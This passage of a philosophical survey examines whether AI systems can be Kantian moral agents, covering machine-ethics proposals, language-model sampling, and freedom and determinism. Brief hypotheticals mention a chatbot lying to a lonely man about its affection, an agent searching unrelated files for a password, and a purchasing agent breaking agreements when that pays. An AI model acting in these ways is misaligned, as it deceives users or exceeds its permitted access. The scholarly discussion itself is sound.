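Hooker and Kim say that behavior counts as action if it is reasonable to attribute reasons to the agent, which sounds like a test for an observer to apply. They cite Kant's remark at 4:458 that the intelligible world is only a standpoint, but for Kant that standpoint belongs to whoever is deciding what to do. An observer can attribute reasons too readily. Chess commentators say that a program moved its pawn to free its bishop, and this explanation is coherent whether or not the program has reasons.

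Hooker and Kim can reply that their theory also requires more than an observer's story. The machine has to supply the reasons itself, and its action has to result from a plan that contains them. This excludes an ordinary chess program, even one connected to a second program that invents a plausible reason for each move afterwards. An observer then has to judge whether a machine really acted on the reasons it gave, as we have to do with other people. Kant also means his argument at 4:448 to cover every rational being that has a will, not only himself.

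This is a good reply, and it makes the theory more demanding than its definition of action suggests. But it also means that an observer's judgment is only evidence of whether a machine occupies the practical standpoint. A machine occupies it if it has to decide what to do and cannot regard the outcome as already settled, even if nobody else thinks so. Judging its explanations coherent does not put it in that position.

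### A rational being that never suspects a moral law

A passage in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793) creates a more serious problem. Kant writes that in our humanity reason serves other incentives, while in our personality it dictates laws unconditionally (6:26–28). He adds in a footnote at 6:26 that, as far as we can tell, a being can have reason that is unable to determine its choice unconditionally. Even the most rational being might need some object of inclination to move it. It could reason carefully about how to get the greatest total of what it wanted without ever suspecting that a moral law existed. Kant says that if the law were not already in us, no amount of clever reasoning would produce it.

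An artificial agent might buy supplies for a company. It compares prices, predicts shortages, and keeps its agreements as long as the company's reputation is worth more than the company would gain by breaking them. It can explain every decision. It acts for reasons in the ordinary sense, but nothing in this description implies that it has what Kant calls personality.

Hooker and Kim would say that coherence already contains the moral law, so an agent that reasoned consistently would have to accept the generalization principle. This depends on their inference from "my reason would justify anyone" to "I choose that everyone should act on it", which looks doubtful. A tennis player who wants to win recognizes that her opponent has an equally good reason to try to win, but she does not choose that her opponent should win. Her own wish to win is coherent, even though they can't both succeed. Likewise,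 the buying agent could accept that any company in its position would have a reason to break the agreement, and still hope that the others keep theirs. To show that the agent is mistaken, Hooker and Kim would need a reason for acting only on principles that everyone could act on at once. Kant's footnote suggests that the agent would not find such a reason just by thinking harder about how to get what it wants.

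Some Kantians believe this gap can be closed. Korsgaard argues, roughly, that someone who treats her ends as worth pursuing because she has chosen them must value her capacity to choose, and must then value it in other people too. If that argument works, the buying agent is committed to valuing other people's capacity to choose, even if it doesn't realize this. But the argument applies only if the agent regards its ends as worth pursuing and doesn't merely pursue them.

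Howells-Whitaker and Lazar have an easier reply, because they do not try to derive morality from rationality. They quote Rawls's view that merely rational agents lack a sense of justice and do not recognize the independent validity of other people's claims. They would not count a system with only the second moral power as a person, and such a system would be much like the being in Kant's footnote. The footnote is therefore an objection to the claim that acting for reasons *of any kind* is enough. It leaves open whether a machine could be a moral agent if it could also act for moral reasons because they were moral.

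### Sampling and commitment

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026), an engineer at the Technion, denies that language models act for reasons. Keshet argues that only an agent who can make commitments is morally responsible. Such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and must be able to regard its actions as its own. A man who thinks there is a dog in an empty yard is mistaken, but a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is only faulty, because its reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer in this respect.

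At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every word or fragment that might come next, and a separate procedure selects one. The procedure may always take the most probable, or it may draw at random, perhaps from a short list of likely candidates. When it draws at random, the same question can get different answers. Keshet says that randomness makes a system neither the author of what it produces nor responsible for it, though the varying answers may look like choices among alternatives. Kant would agree, because he denies that a free will is lawless. Someone who decided by rolling dice whether to keep her promises would not be giving herself a law.

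However, if a language model makes choices, it more plausibly makes them in the calculation that makes some answers likely and others unlikely than in sampling, so a defender of machine agency does not have to say that sampling is choosing. When a model gives almost all the probability to refusing a request, the random draw hardly matters, and developers can switch the randomness off without making the model any more or less of an agent. Keshet also says that training does not involve sampling, which is true of pretraining but not of the feedback stage, where raters score answers the model has sampled. Even so, training a model on its own answers does not make them its commitments.

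Keshet's point about commitment is harder to answer. A model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another write a justification for breaking them, and he says it has no capacity to reconcile the two or to treat either as authoritative. People contradict themselves too, but a person who is shown the contradiction can withdraw one of the statements and still hold herself to that next week. A model shown both of its statements can also withdraw one, but unless something preserves the correction, the next conversation starts as if it had never happened.

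Howells-Whitaker and Lazar can reply that they do not consider a bare model a candidate for personhood either. They have in mind a model inside a larger system that gives it memory, stable dispositions and continuing commitments. Such a system could promise a report by Friday, turn down a conflicting task on Wednesday because of the promise, and apologize on Saturday if the report was late.

Keshet would say that this only simulates commitment, because statistical patterns govern everything the model does. But a complete description of a man's neurons does not show that he had no reason for holding his breath, and Keshet himself accepts that freedom does not require an absence of causes. He therefore needs the further claim that nothing the system represents means anything *to it*. He bases this claim on the work of the philosopher John Searle, who argued that manipulating symbols by rules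 is not enough for understanding, and Stevan Harnad, who argued that symbols defined only by other symbols have no meaning of their own. Keshet notes that some models now process images and sound, but he cites studies in which they neglect this input in favor of text. These studies suggest that such a model has a weak connection to the world, not that it has none.

Even so, memory does not show whether the promise is the system's own. A diary note reading "report due Friday" affects what a woman does because she regards the promise as hers. Kant similarly holds that no incentive can determine a free will unless the person has incorporated it into her maxim (6:24). The system may have adopted its record of the promise in this way, or the record may be just one more input that changes its output. Its behavior that week could be the same in either case.

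### Acting as if for purposes

In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence as a Moral Agent in Kant's Ethics*, Çilingir (2024) makes the weaker proposal that Kant's view of purposes in nature may allow us to *interpret* an AI system as a being that acts for purposes. Çilingir still denies that a machine can be a moral agent in Kant's sense, because programmers impose its tasks.

Kant sets out that view in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). He thinks we cannot understand living things through mechanical causes alone. A tree produces leaves, and the leaves keep the tree alive, so a botanist has to ask what the leaves are for. Kant regards this as a principle for guiding research, and it does not justify concluding that the tree or nature intends anything (5:375).

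An engineer might study an artificial agent in the same way. If it has opened several unrelated files, she may find out why more quickly by supposing that it is looking for a password, without believing that it wants one. Keshet could accept this, since he agrees that treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires can help us predict it.

It is less clear that Kant's account of organisms applies to machines. He contrasts a tree with a watch, whose parts move each other but do not produce or repair each other (5:374). We don't need to treat a watch as if it had a purpose, because the watchmaker gave it one. The same is true of a rule-based program. A trained network is different because no one decided what each of its parts should do, and researchers have to discover their functions much as anatomists do with an organ. Çilingir's proposal therefore suits language models better than rule-based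 programs. But it gives us no reason to hold language models answerable for what they do, since we can interpret a tree's roots as seeking water without holding the tree answerable for the pavement they crack.

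## The view that machines can apply Kant's tests without being moral agents

A machine might do what Kant's ethics requires without having a will, just as a calculator gives the right sum without understanding addition. People who hold this view usually accept that machines lack autonomy. They want to use the categorical imperative as a procedure for screening a machine's rules, and they aim only for the machine to act in conformity with duty. Most objections to machine agency then no longer matter, but the procedure has to give the right answers without an agent who understands what it is for.

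### Three Kantian machines

Powers (2006) argues in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* that rule-based ethics suits machines because computers can process rules, and that programmers could formalize the procedure in Kant's formula of universal law. Powers considers three accounts of how that procedure works. In the simplest, called mere consistency, a program deduces actions from facts and rejects a maxim if universalizing it produces a contradiction.

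Kant's example of a false promise (4:422) shows what applying such a test requires. A man's maxim is "If I need money and know I can't repay it, I will promise to repay it, in order to get a loan." Let N(x) mean that x needs money and knows he can't repay it, P(x) that x promises to repay, and L(x) that x gets a loan because a lender believes the promise. D means that no lender believes such promises. ∀x means "for every person x", → means "if … then", and ¬ means "not".

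1. The maxim of the man, a: if N(a), then P(a), in order that L(a).
2. The universalized maxim: ∀x (N(x) → P(x)).
3. The man acts on his maxim and succeeds: N(a), P(a) and L(a).
4. A fact about lenders: if everyone in this position makes the promise, lenders stop believing it. So ∀x (N(x) → P(x)) → D.
5. A fact about loans: nobody gets a loan through a promise that no lender believes. So D → ¬L(a).
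6. Steps 2 and 4 give D, and D and step 5 give ¬L(a), which contradicts L(a) in step 3.

Steps 2 and 3 are consistent by themselves, so a program that checked only the form of the rule would approve the false promise. The program also needs the man's purpose, since everyone could go on making promises that nobody believed, and it needs the facts in steps 4 and 5, which are open to dispute. If few borrowers were in this position, a bank might expect some false promises and charge everyone more interest, which would make step 4 false. Kant accepts that applying morality to human beings requires knowledge of human beings (4:412), but a programmer has to supply that knowledge or find a way for the machine to acquire it. Engineers would also have to restrict the language in which the machine represents its maxims, because Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no procedure can settle every question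 of validity in a logic that allows "for every x", and the same holds for consistency.

### Exceptions, coherence and the will

Powers's second machine uses commonsense reasoning and a nonmonotonic logic, in which a new premise can remove an earlier conclusion, unlike in ordinary deduction. For example, a program might conclude that a borrower ought to return a car when its owner asks for it, then withdraw that conclusion when given the premise that the owner is drunk. McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, reports Powers's argument that Kant needs such reasoning too. Kant condemns suicide from self-love by adding the premise that the purpose of self-love is to further life, but he might allow someone to die to save others. The logic lets a program withdraw a conclusion, but someone still has to specify which facts justify keeping the car, such as the owner's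 drunkenness but not the owner's bad manners.

On the third account, deliberation resembles belief revision. A person who learns something that conflicts with her beliefs gives up some of them to restore consistency, and a machine would adjust its maxims in a similar way. But a machine that started with no maxims could accept almost any maxim as its first. One that already held "Do whatever raises sales" might reject "Warn customers about side effects" because the two conflict. For Kant, the fact that an agent already holds a maxim does not give it authority.

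Consistency tests also miss some of Kant's duties. Kant grants that a world in which nobody helped anyone could exist, but he argues that no one could *will* such a world, because everyone sometimes needs help (4:423). McDonald points out that a test for whether people could all act on a maxim cannot detect this contradiction in the will. According to McDonald, Powers also objects that the formula identifies only what is forbidden. This seems too strong, since if it is wrong never to help anyone, it is obligatory to help sometimes. But that duty depends on a contradiction in the will, which is a problem for anyone who says that the machine has no will. If the machine wants nothing and needs no help, the universalized maxim has nothing to contradict. The machine could still work out what a *human being* could not will, but it would then be testing maxims on people's behalf.

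### The ambulance

Hooker and Kim describe a self-driving ambulance that may use its siren in emergencies. Its designer adds many narrower rules, such as "If a patient needs non-emergency transport from X to Y between 9 and 10 am, and the siren would make the trip faster, use the siren and take route Z." Each rule passes the universalization test because it covers so few trips that other drivers would keep making way even if every ambulance followed it. Together, though, the rules amount to using the siren whenever it saves time. That general policy fails the test, because if every ambulance followed it, drivers would ignore sirens and using them would no longer save time.

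Hooker and Kim conclude that we must test the general policy, because it states the designer's real reason and she derived the narrow rules from it. Testing the real reason handles her trick, but it can also give the wrong answer. A woman might swim at seven in the morning because the pool is empty then. Her plan fails the test because it would not work if everyone adopted it, yet she does nothing wrong.

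The real reason is harder to identify when a neural network decides whether to use the siren. Hooker and Kim say the designer must then investigate what would happen if all ambulances did as the network indicates. She might discover that drivers would stop making way, but that would not give her the reason for the decision, because the network might use the siren on routine trips without anyone having adopted that policy. Kant's test applies to maxims, and if the machine has no will, the only maxim available is the designer's, which may be no more specific than "I will use whatever the training produces."

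### Whether a transformer can replace judgment

The ambulance illustrates an older objection to Kant. Elizabeth Anscombe and Jonathan Dancy argued that the categorical imperative can test a maxim but does not determine which facts to include in it. In Dancy's example, causing someone pain is wrong, but not if the pain is a lawful punishment, unless the court convicted an innocent person.

Sanwoolu (2025) thinks Kant can answer this by appealing to practical judgment, and follows Sabina Vaccarino Bremner's account of how it works. Suppose a man has promised to give Toby $5,000. He knows that he should keep his promises, but he made this one under duress. Because of the rule, he asks whether he made a promise, and because of the duress, he revises the rule to allow breaking promises made under duress. He then tests the revised maxim.

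Sanwoolu denies that AI systems have practical judgment or are moral agents. But she argues that the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, gives them something "functionally equivalent" to practical judgment. A transformer calculates how much each word in a passage should influence its representation of the others, a process called self-attention. Sanwoolu infers the equivalence from how a transformer handles a word like "lies" in "Speak no lies" and "He lies down." A human reader uses judgment to place the word under the right concept, and the transformer gets the same result by attending to "speak" or "down".

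A transformer's use of self-attention to process context is not enough to show that it can perform the function of practical judgment. A translator could translate "He threatened me until I promised" perfectly and still believe that the speaker must keep the promise. Every transformer also has self-attention, including untrained models and models that predict protein shapes. If some transformers can perform the function of practical judgment, the ability must come from their training, and the evidence for it has to come from how they handle moral cases.

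In one such case, Sanwoolu told Gemini, Google's language model, that Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven, and asked it to state his maxim as a Kantian would. Gemini suggested that Harry was willing to use the oven even though it wasted energy, and rejected this maxim because universal use of such appliances would deplete resources. When she asked for other possible maxims, it listed three, including "I will use this inefficient oven because I cannot afford a more efficient one." According to its response, this maxim might pass or fail depending on how it was framed.

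Sanwoolu regards the mention of poverty as simulated sensitivity to a morally relevant fact. She concedes that Gemini argued mainly from bad consequences, whereas a Kantian would look for a contradiction in the will, and that its answers are not evidence of moral deliberation. But she had told it nothing about Harry's finances. Gemini usefully listed facts that *might* matter, but it did not identify the ones that did. A careful human Kantian would have had to ask why Harry used that oven. And if the verdict depends on how one frames the maxim, Dancy's objection still stands.

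The equivalence is therefore more an assumption than a result, though it may be true of some models. If a model noticed duress or an unjust conviction as reliably as a thoughtful person, even when the wording of the case changed, that would be enough for Sanwoolu's argument, whether or not the model had a will. One conversation about an oven cannot show that a model is this reliable.

Sanwoolu's proposal for training such a model has a different problem. She suggests using inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers an agent's goals from its behavior, and having the system observe a Kantian agent. But Kant's prudent merchant and an honest one charge the same prices, so the system could not learn from their conduct which maxim either was acting on. It would also need to learn from their reasoning, and people sometimes misstate their reasons.

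### Persons and mere means

Hooker and Kim, together with Thomas Donaldson, have proposed a division of labor between neural networks, which gather the facts, and moral principles stated in deontic modal logic, a logic of obligation and possibility. They want to avoid deriving what machines ought to do from what people actually do, since people's behavior includes their biases. McDonald gives their version of the universalization test as:

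◇ₐ P[∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a)]

An action passes the first test if the agent can rationally believe it possible that everyone takes certain conditions to justify the action while the agent is in those conditions and does it. A second principle requires an agent's plans to be consistent with other agents' plans, and a third requires the agent to maximize utility.

McDonald objects that to apply the formula, a machine would need to understand belief, rationality and other people's reasons. This objection is weaker now than it was in 2022, because language models can now describe in some detail what would happen if everyone acted on a plan, although their descriptions may be wrong. McDonald's other objections concern the principles themselves. If two guests want the last slice of brie at a party and one gets there first, she thwarts the other's plan but does nothing wrong. The principle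 about plans can also be too lax. Hooker and Kim allow a nursing-home robot to report, against a patient's wishes, that she has refused her medicine, because her desire for secrecy is not a plan of action. Many people would think that her desire still counts for something.

McDonald gives two cases that satisfy all three principles and still seem wrong. In Lock, buyers of self-driving cars agree that the doors will stay locked unless what they are about to do benefits the greatest number of people. In Veer, everyone agrees that a car about to crash may swerve into a smaller group of pedestrians to save the people inside. McDonald thinks both agreements treat people merely as means, which Kant's formula of humanity forbids. A neural network could not supply this judgment to the logic as a fact, because it takes ethical insight to recognize a person, or to distinguish using someone as a means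 from using them *merely* as a means.

Veer supports this conclusion in a way McDonald may not have intended. The pedestrians' deaths don't help save the passengers, who would be just as safe if the pavement were empty. So the car endangers the pedestrians without obviously *using* them, and the policy may be wrong for some other reason. If philosophers can disagree about such a simple case, a programmer can't simply add "mere means" as another variable.

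McDonald's point that philosophers define "person" inconsistently is weaker, because children recognize people without a definition, and a machine might learn to do so in ordinary cases too. Kant also offers some guidance when he says that the victim of a false promise cannot possibly agree to the way the borrower treats him (4:429–430). That criterion is easier to apply than an appeal to insight alone, but someone still has to judge what a person could agree to, and a signed contract evidently does not settle that.

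These cases are also a problem for Sanwoolu's proposal. She recommends using only the formula of universal law, which she thinks avoids the other formulas' strict requirements about rationality, the will and moral agency. She expects it to give the same results as the others because Kant thought all his formulas amounted to the same law. If he was right, Lock and Veer should also fail a proper test of universal law. They pass the logical version, which suggests that this version leaves out part of what Kant meant.

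### Right instead of ethics

Ava Thomas Wright's *Rightful Machines*, a chapter in Kim and Schönecker, proposes a different standard. Kant divides the *Metaphysics of Morals* into a doctrine of right and a doctrine of virtue. Duties of right concern only outward conduct, and others may force us to fulfil them. Duties of virtue concern our ends and motives, which nobody can force us to adopt. An action is right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law (6:230). Someone who pays a debt only because he fears a lawsuit has completely fulfilled his duty of right, although his action has no moral worth.

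Duties of right seem to suit machines very well. Wright argues that a machine needs no particular motive to fulfil them, and less judgment than it would need for duties of virtue. It is much easier to say what a statute on helping at the scene of a car accident requires than what kindness requires. Even if a machine later became autonomous in Kant's sense, forcing it to respect other people's rights might not violate its own rights.

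Wright also wants to protect people from the moral opinions of machines and their designers. In the Moral Machine Experiment, an online study with millions of participants, most thought a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare the young over the old and people of higher status over those of lower status. Wright says a car built to act on such preferences would be immoral, because it would not respect people as equals.

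Wright uses her approach to answer the trolley problem. Most people would steer a runaway trolley away from five people and toward one, but would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. In the footbridge case, the man's legal right not to be killed takes priority over an ethical duty to rescue the five. But the trolley's driver has legal duties not to kill anyone on either track. Wright thinks that when such duties conflict, it is rational to violate as few of them as possible, but that a legitimate public authority must ultimately settle the matter, since nobody could consent to the enforcement of contradictory laws.

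Ordinary laws can conflict too. If one ordinance requires drivers to stop at stop signs and another forbids stopping in front of military bases, the two conflict when someone puts up a stop sign in front of a base. Standard deontic logic cannot describe this situation because it rules out conflicting obligations. Wright considers nonmonotonic logic promising but tends to prefer a logic of belief revision, which makes changes to the rules explicit. Powers's second and third machines use these kinds of reasoning, but Wright adds an authority that decides which rule gives way, which both machines lacked.

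Law still requires judgment. Drivers have to take reasonable care, and courts often ask what someone knew or intended, even when they don't ask why that person obeyed the law. Someone must also judge whether the authority is legitimate, and a machine that enforced an unjust law perfectly would be worse than one that enforced it carelessly.

The main difficulty for language models is that the doctrine of right permits too much. Kant says that telling people something untrue does not by itself violate their rights, because it is up to them whether to believe it (6:238). A chatbot could therefore flatter a lonely man and lie to him about its affection without violating any duty of right, provided it took nothing that was his. Legislators could prohibit some of this, but Kant's objection to the rest belongs to ethics. Duties of right are a sensible minimum for a self-driving car, whose worst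 failures injure people, but they are not enough for a machine that gives people advice.

### Who answers for the machine

Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves argue that AI systems have no duties, because only moral agents can have them. Sanwoolu agrees that we cannot hold a system accountable, but thinks we can constrain it. If banking software overpays a customer or a sniffer dog misses a shipment of drugs, the moral consequences can be serious, but we don't blame the software or the dog.

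But if the machine cannot have duties, the constraints on it must express duties of the people who build and use it. This applies to Wright's proposal too, since for Kant right is a relation between one person's choice and another's. If a self-driving car has no power of choice, strictly speaking its owner or manufacturer owes it to pedestrians to ensure that the car stops. Hooker and Kim likewise say that until machines are truly autonomous, we should apply the ethical tests to their designers.

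Nagl (2022) argues in *Digital Technology* that algorithms carry out what Kant calls imperatives of skill, which leave open whether the end is good, so people have to assess the results. A machine that screened its own rules would do part of this assessment itself. But it would apply Kant's test only because someone had built it to, and if an engineer replaced the test with a check on profits, it would apply that instead. Kant found no moral worth in the merchant's honesty because it depended on something other than the moral law. The machine's good conduct does too, so he would find no moral worth in it either.

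It may be hard to say which people are responsible. A hospital manager might ask only for faster trips, while a programmer writes the narrow rules about the siren without looking at them together. Kant holds that we can impute the bad results of a wrongful action to the person who did it (6:228). If the manager and the programmer were careless, they are answerable for the patient who dies because drivers no longer make way for ambulances, even though neither decided to use the siren on any particular trip.

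## Whether physical causation excludes freedom in machines but not in people

People who want machines to apply Kant's tests without being moral agents usually assume that machines are not free. The quickest argument for this appeals to physics, and Schönecker sketches it in his chapter of Kim and Schönecker before he turns to feelings. He argues that morality makes sense only if practical reason is free, and that freedom includes independence from natural causality. Physical laws determine everything a computer does, so it has no freedom and no practical reason. Human beings, however, have moral obligations, so they must be free.

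León (2025), in *Kant y la cuestión del juicio moral*, also denies that AI systems have transcendental freedom. As León explains Kant, human beings are subject both to natural causality and to a causality of freedom. Animals are subject only to natural causality and so make no moral judgments, and a machine would presumably be in the same position. León adds that an action guided by the causality of freedom escapes the causal chains of the sensible world. If that were Kant's view, physics would separate people from machines, because someone who traced the causes of a human action would eventually find a gap that is absent from the causes of a computer's output.

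But physics may not be deterministic. On the usual interpretation, quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for some events, and quantum computers use such events. Schönecker replies that this does not make the machine free, because freedom is also the capacity to determine oneself by a law, and chance is lawless. Kant similarly says that exempting a person's actions from natural necessity would hand him over to "blind chance" (5:95). Suppose a particle from space flips a bit in a bank's computer, causing it to cancel a poor woman's debt. Nothing in the program explains the cancellation, but it isn't an act of generosity. The same would be true if a random event in a banker's brain made his hand sign the cancellation form.

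### The thief and the eclipse

Kant thinks that free actions still have causes in the sensible world. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he considers a man who commits a theft (5:95). The theft follows from earlier causes, and the past is no longer in the man's power, so by the laws of nature he could not have avoided stealing. Kant says that if we knew all of a man's motives and every circumstance that could influence them, we could calculate his future conduct as certainly as a solar or lunar eclipse and still maintain that he was free (5:99).

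We could maintain this because of the man's intelligible character, the timeless ground of his conduct. So for Kant, the fact that physical laws determine what something does does not show that it is unfree. The argument about computers also needs the premise that computers have no intelligible character. Schönecker explains in a footnote that Kant thinks a moral agent needs absolute spontaneity, which determinism excludes, and that Kant can reconcile spontaneity with determinism only by distinguishing the sensible world from the intelligible one. But in his sketch, Schönecker applies this distinction to people without explaining why it should not also apply to computers.

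The missing premise seems impossible to know. The claim that a computer has no intelligible character is about the computer as it is in itself, which Kant places beyond our knowledge. Kant even says that, for objects of the senses in general, nothing prevents us from ascribing to what underlies them a causality that does not appear (A538–539/B566–567). He then supposes only that *some* natural causes have such a power (A545/B573), so he isn't committed to saying that stones are free. But he offers no way to tell which causes have it by examining them.

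An engineer who looks inside a machine finds only transistors switching on and off, and a surgeon would likewise find only cells and fluid in the thief's head. Tobias Schlicht, in another chapter of Kim and Schönecker, describes a letter from Kant to the physician Samuel Thomas Sömmerring, who speculated that the fluid in the brain's ventricles might be the organ of the soul. Kant advised him to leave out the idea of a seat of the soul, because that idea would require the soul to be present at a place. If we cannot expect to locate freedom in a brain, our failure to locate it in a circuit does not show that the machine lacks it.

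This parity objection shows that determinism does not exclude freedom in machines, but it gives no reason to think that any machine is free. Schlicht discusses the philosopher Andrew Brook, who goes further. Brook thinks Kant's neutrality about the mind's real nature anticipates the modern idea that many different materials could realize the same mental functions. But if we don't know what underlies the mind, it may be something no machine could have. Schlicht questions whether Kant would have accepted that a physical mechanism could realize the mind's spontaneity.

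Kant only imagined predicting human conduct as we predict an eclipse, but developers can already do something similar with language models. If they keep a model's parameters fixed, switch off random sampling, give it the same text again and have the computer do the arithmetic in the same order, the model gives the same answer. Kant grants that human conduct is just as fixed, so a Kantian cannot argue that this repeatability rules out freedom in the machine, even though many people will feel that it does. The two kinds of prediction still differ, because an astronomer calculates an eclipse from laws without having to reproduce it, whereas a developer can learn a model's answer by rerunning it, without having any idea why it gives that answer.

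### The turnspit

Kant rejects the idea that people are free because their own thoughts lead them to act (5:96–97). Some use this idea to distinguish people from computers, which they say merely go through physical states. Some philosophers call human actions free in a "comparative" sense, because their causes are ideas in our own minds that arouse our desires. In the same sense, we sometimes call a projectile's motion free because nothing pushes it while it is in flight, and we say that a clock moves its hands freely because nobody has to push them.

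Kant replies that it makes no difference whether the causes are inside or outside us, or whether they are instincts or thoughts. If an idea determines what the thief does, and an earlier state determined that idea, his action still results from a past he can no longer change. Kant borrows Leibniz's distinction between a material automaton, moved by matter, and a spiritual automaton, moved by ideas. Both belong to what Kant calls the mechanism of nature, and he points out that things subject to it need not be actual machines. If our will had only the freedom of a spiritual automaton, he says, it would be "nothing better than the freedom of a turnspit." A turnspit is a device for roasting meat that keeps turning by itself once wound up.

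Kant denies that an action is free just because its causes are internal, even when those causes are psychological. This is a problem for anyone who argues that a language model is free because its answers come from its own internal representations. The same point applies to a woman who returns a lost wallet because she imagines how worried its owner must be. Considered only as the result of a series of mental events, her action is no freer than the motion of a turnspit, which turns by itself once it has been wound up. Kant thinks that she is free, but for a different reason.

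Schlicht mentions several writers who suggest that activity the brain generates itself may be the neural counterpart of Kant's spontaneity, though he thinks nobody has justified this in any detail. The turnspit passage is another reason to doubt this suggestion. Even when nothing outside prompts the brain's activity, it still follows from the brain's previous state. If such activity were enough, a computer that tidied its files overnight without instructions would have spontaneity too.

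Kant demands more than this because he wants to preserve the judgment that the theft *ought* not to have happened, which he thinks makes sense only if the man could have left it undone. Kant says that a man who has done wrong may describe his action to himself as an oversight, or as the natural result of habits he carelessly let grow, but still can't silence the accuser within him if he knows that he was in his senses at the time (5:98). The determinist Joseph Priestley, an English chemist and philosopher, called remorse absurd. Kant praises his candor and prefers it to the evasions of people who keep the word "freedom" while accepting that everything we do is mechanism.

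### Compatibilists

Many philosophers today are compatibilists, who hold that people can be free and responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that someone acts of her own free will if the desire that moves her is one she wants to be moved by, so an addict who hates his addiction does not take the drug of his own free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process in them that responds to reasons and that they have, in a certain sense, made their own. Kant would regard both accounts as versions of comparative freedom.

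For compatibilists, physical determination is no more of a problem for a machine's freedom than for a person's. If freedom depends on responsiveness to reasons, we have to find out whether the machine would have acted differently if there had been a good reason to, and whether the process that responded was its own. A machine might well fail either test, but not because its behavior is physically caused.

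Compatibilists have some difficulty with agents designed to act as they do. Alfred Mele imagines a goddess who creates a human zygote in exactly the state that will lead the resulting man, thirty years later, to do a certain thing. He grows up normally, thinks the matter over and does it. Some compatibilists accept that he is responsible, and they cannot then excuse a machine merely because someone designed it to act as it does. Others deny that he is responsible, and they have to explain why the goddess's plan matters, since he would have had the same thoughts if the zygote had come about by accident.

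In 1991, Covrigaru and Lindsay proposed the idea of a deterministic autonomous system. People perceive such a system as autonomous when it shows certain kinds of goal-directed behavior, but its autonomy is not a real property. Hooker and Kim object that if autonomy is an illusion, it is unclear how free choice and ethics are possible. Their objection works against this proposal but not against compatibilism in general, because a system can in fact respond to reasons whether or not anyone notices.

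Hooker and Kim also mention brain scans that detect changes a few seconds before a person decides to move a finger. These scans seem to show that the brain has already made the decision, but compatibilists can say that the earlier changes are part of how the person decides. Kant has no reason to be surprised by these changes, since he accepts that a decision has earlier causes.

Kant sometimes sounds like a compatibilist. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* he says that experience proves we have practical freedom, because we can resist an immediate impulse by thinking about what will be useful or harmful later (A802/B830). He adds that when we are asking what to do, it does not matter to us whether this freedom might itself be the product of more remote natural causes (A803/B831). A machine could plausibly show practical freedom in this sense, for example by passing up a small gain now for a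 larger one next month. But in an earlier passage, which León quotes, Kant says that practical freedom requires transcendental freedom (A534/B562). Interpreters disagree about how to reconcile these statements, but in the *Critique of Practical Reason* he says that imputation is impossible without transcendental freedom (5:97).

Compatibilists have the advantage of not needing a hidden difference between people and machines, but they have to give up Kant's claim that the thief could have refrained even though nature made his theft inevitable. They can still say that he could have refrained, meaning that he would have if he had cared more about honesty. Kant would answer that the past also determined how much the thief cared. Someone who thinks the thief's guilt depends on his being able to refrain despite that past will find compatibilism too weak for people, and won't accept it as a standard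 for machines either.

### What we find in ourselves

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (A546/B574), Kant distinguishes human beings from the rest of nature. He argues that we find in ourselves acts of thinking that we cannot attribute to the senses, and that we have no reason to think lifeless or merely animal nature has this capacity.

So a Kantian can say that we have some reason to think of ourselves as having an intelligible character, but no reason to think this of computers, without claiming to know that computers lack one. This reply is sensible, but its conclusion is only that we have no reason to attribute practical reason to computers, whereas Schönecker's argument was supposed to show that they *cannot* have it.

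Kant's remark about lifeless nature may also not cover every possible machine. In the *Groundwork* (4:446), he describes natural necessity as a property of the causality of all beings *that lack reason*, so he is distinguishing beings by whether they have reason, not by whether they are organisms or artifacts. A machine that had reason, even one made of silicon, would not belong with stones and turnspits in the relevant sense. We have to show that a machine lacks reason before we classify it with them, so we can't use the classification as evidence for that.

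The fact of reason also gives each person a ground for believing in her own freedom. Kant says that if we could perceive a person as she is in herself, we would see that the whole chain of her morally significant actions depends on her own spontaneity (5:99). We have no such perception, but the moral law gives us assurance of this dependence. A clerk who is tempted to keep a lost wallet knows that she ought to return it, and concludes that she can. Her reasoning gives her no ground for believing that the computer on her desk is free, or that the man at the next desk is, because she is conscious of the moral law only in her own case.

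### Ascribing freedom to other people

Kant does not doubt that other people are free. He says at 4:447–448 that it is not enough to ascribe freedom to our own will unless we have grounds for ascribing it to all rational beings. The moral law binds us because we are rational beings, so whatever makes it valid for us must hold for all of them. *Freedom Must be Presupposed as a Property of the Will* (Mieth and Rosenthal, 2006) likewise describes the third section of the *Groundwork* as an attempt to show that the moral law is valid for *any* rational will and that it binds ours as an imperative.

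If Kant can show that every rational being with a will acts under the idea of freedom, then a rational machine with a will would be free from the practical standpoint, just as a human being is. But we could be certain of this and still wonder whether a particular computer, or even a particular person, is such a being.

Kant says a little about how we come to regard other people as thinking beings. In a passage that Schönecker quotes while discussing the "I think", Kant writes that outer experience cannot give me any representation of a thinking being, and that I can represent other things as thinking only by transferring my own self-consciousness to them (A346–347/B404–405). He does not say there when we are entitled to do this, and people do it with all sorts of things, including cars.

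In a footnote to the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (5:464), Kant says we may not infer that beavers have reason from the fact that they build dams and people use reason to build houses. We may infer that beavers act on representations and are not mere machines, as Descartes thought they were. Kant thinks this weaker inference is legitimate because we have the same ground for counting beavers as living beings as we have for people. Similar products therefore don't establish a similar cause unless we also have a reason to classify the two producers together in the relevant respect.

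A clerk has grounds to think that the man at the next desk shares her practical reason, since he was born, grew up and learned to speak much as she did. She has no comparable grounds in the case of a language model. Its developers trained it to continue text that people wrote, and this training might explain why it talks about duty as people do, whether or not it has a will. This seems a better reason to treat the man and the model differently than anything about physical causation, but it only supports doubt about the model's freedom and doesn't prove that the model is unfree.

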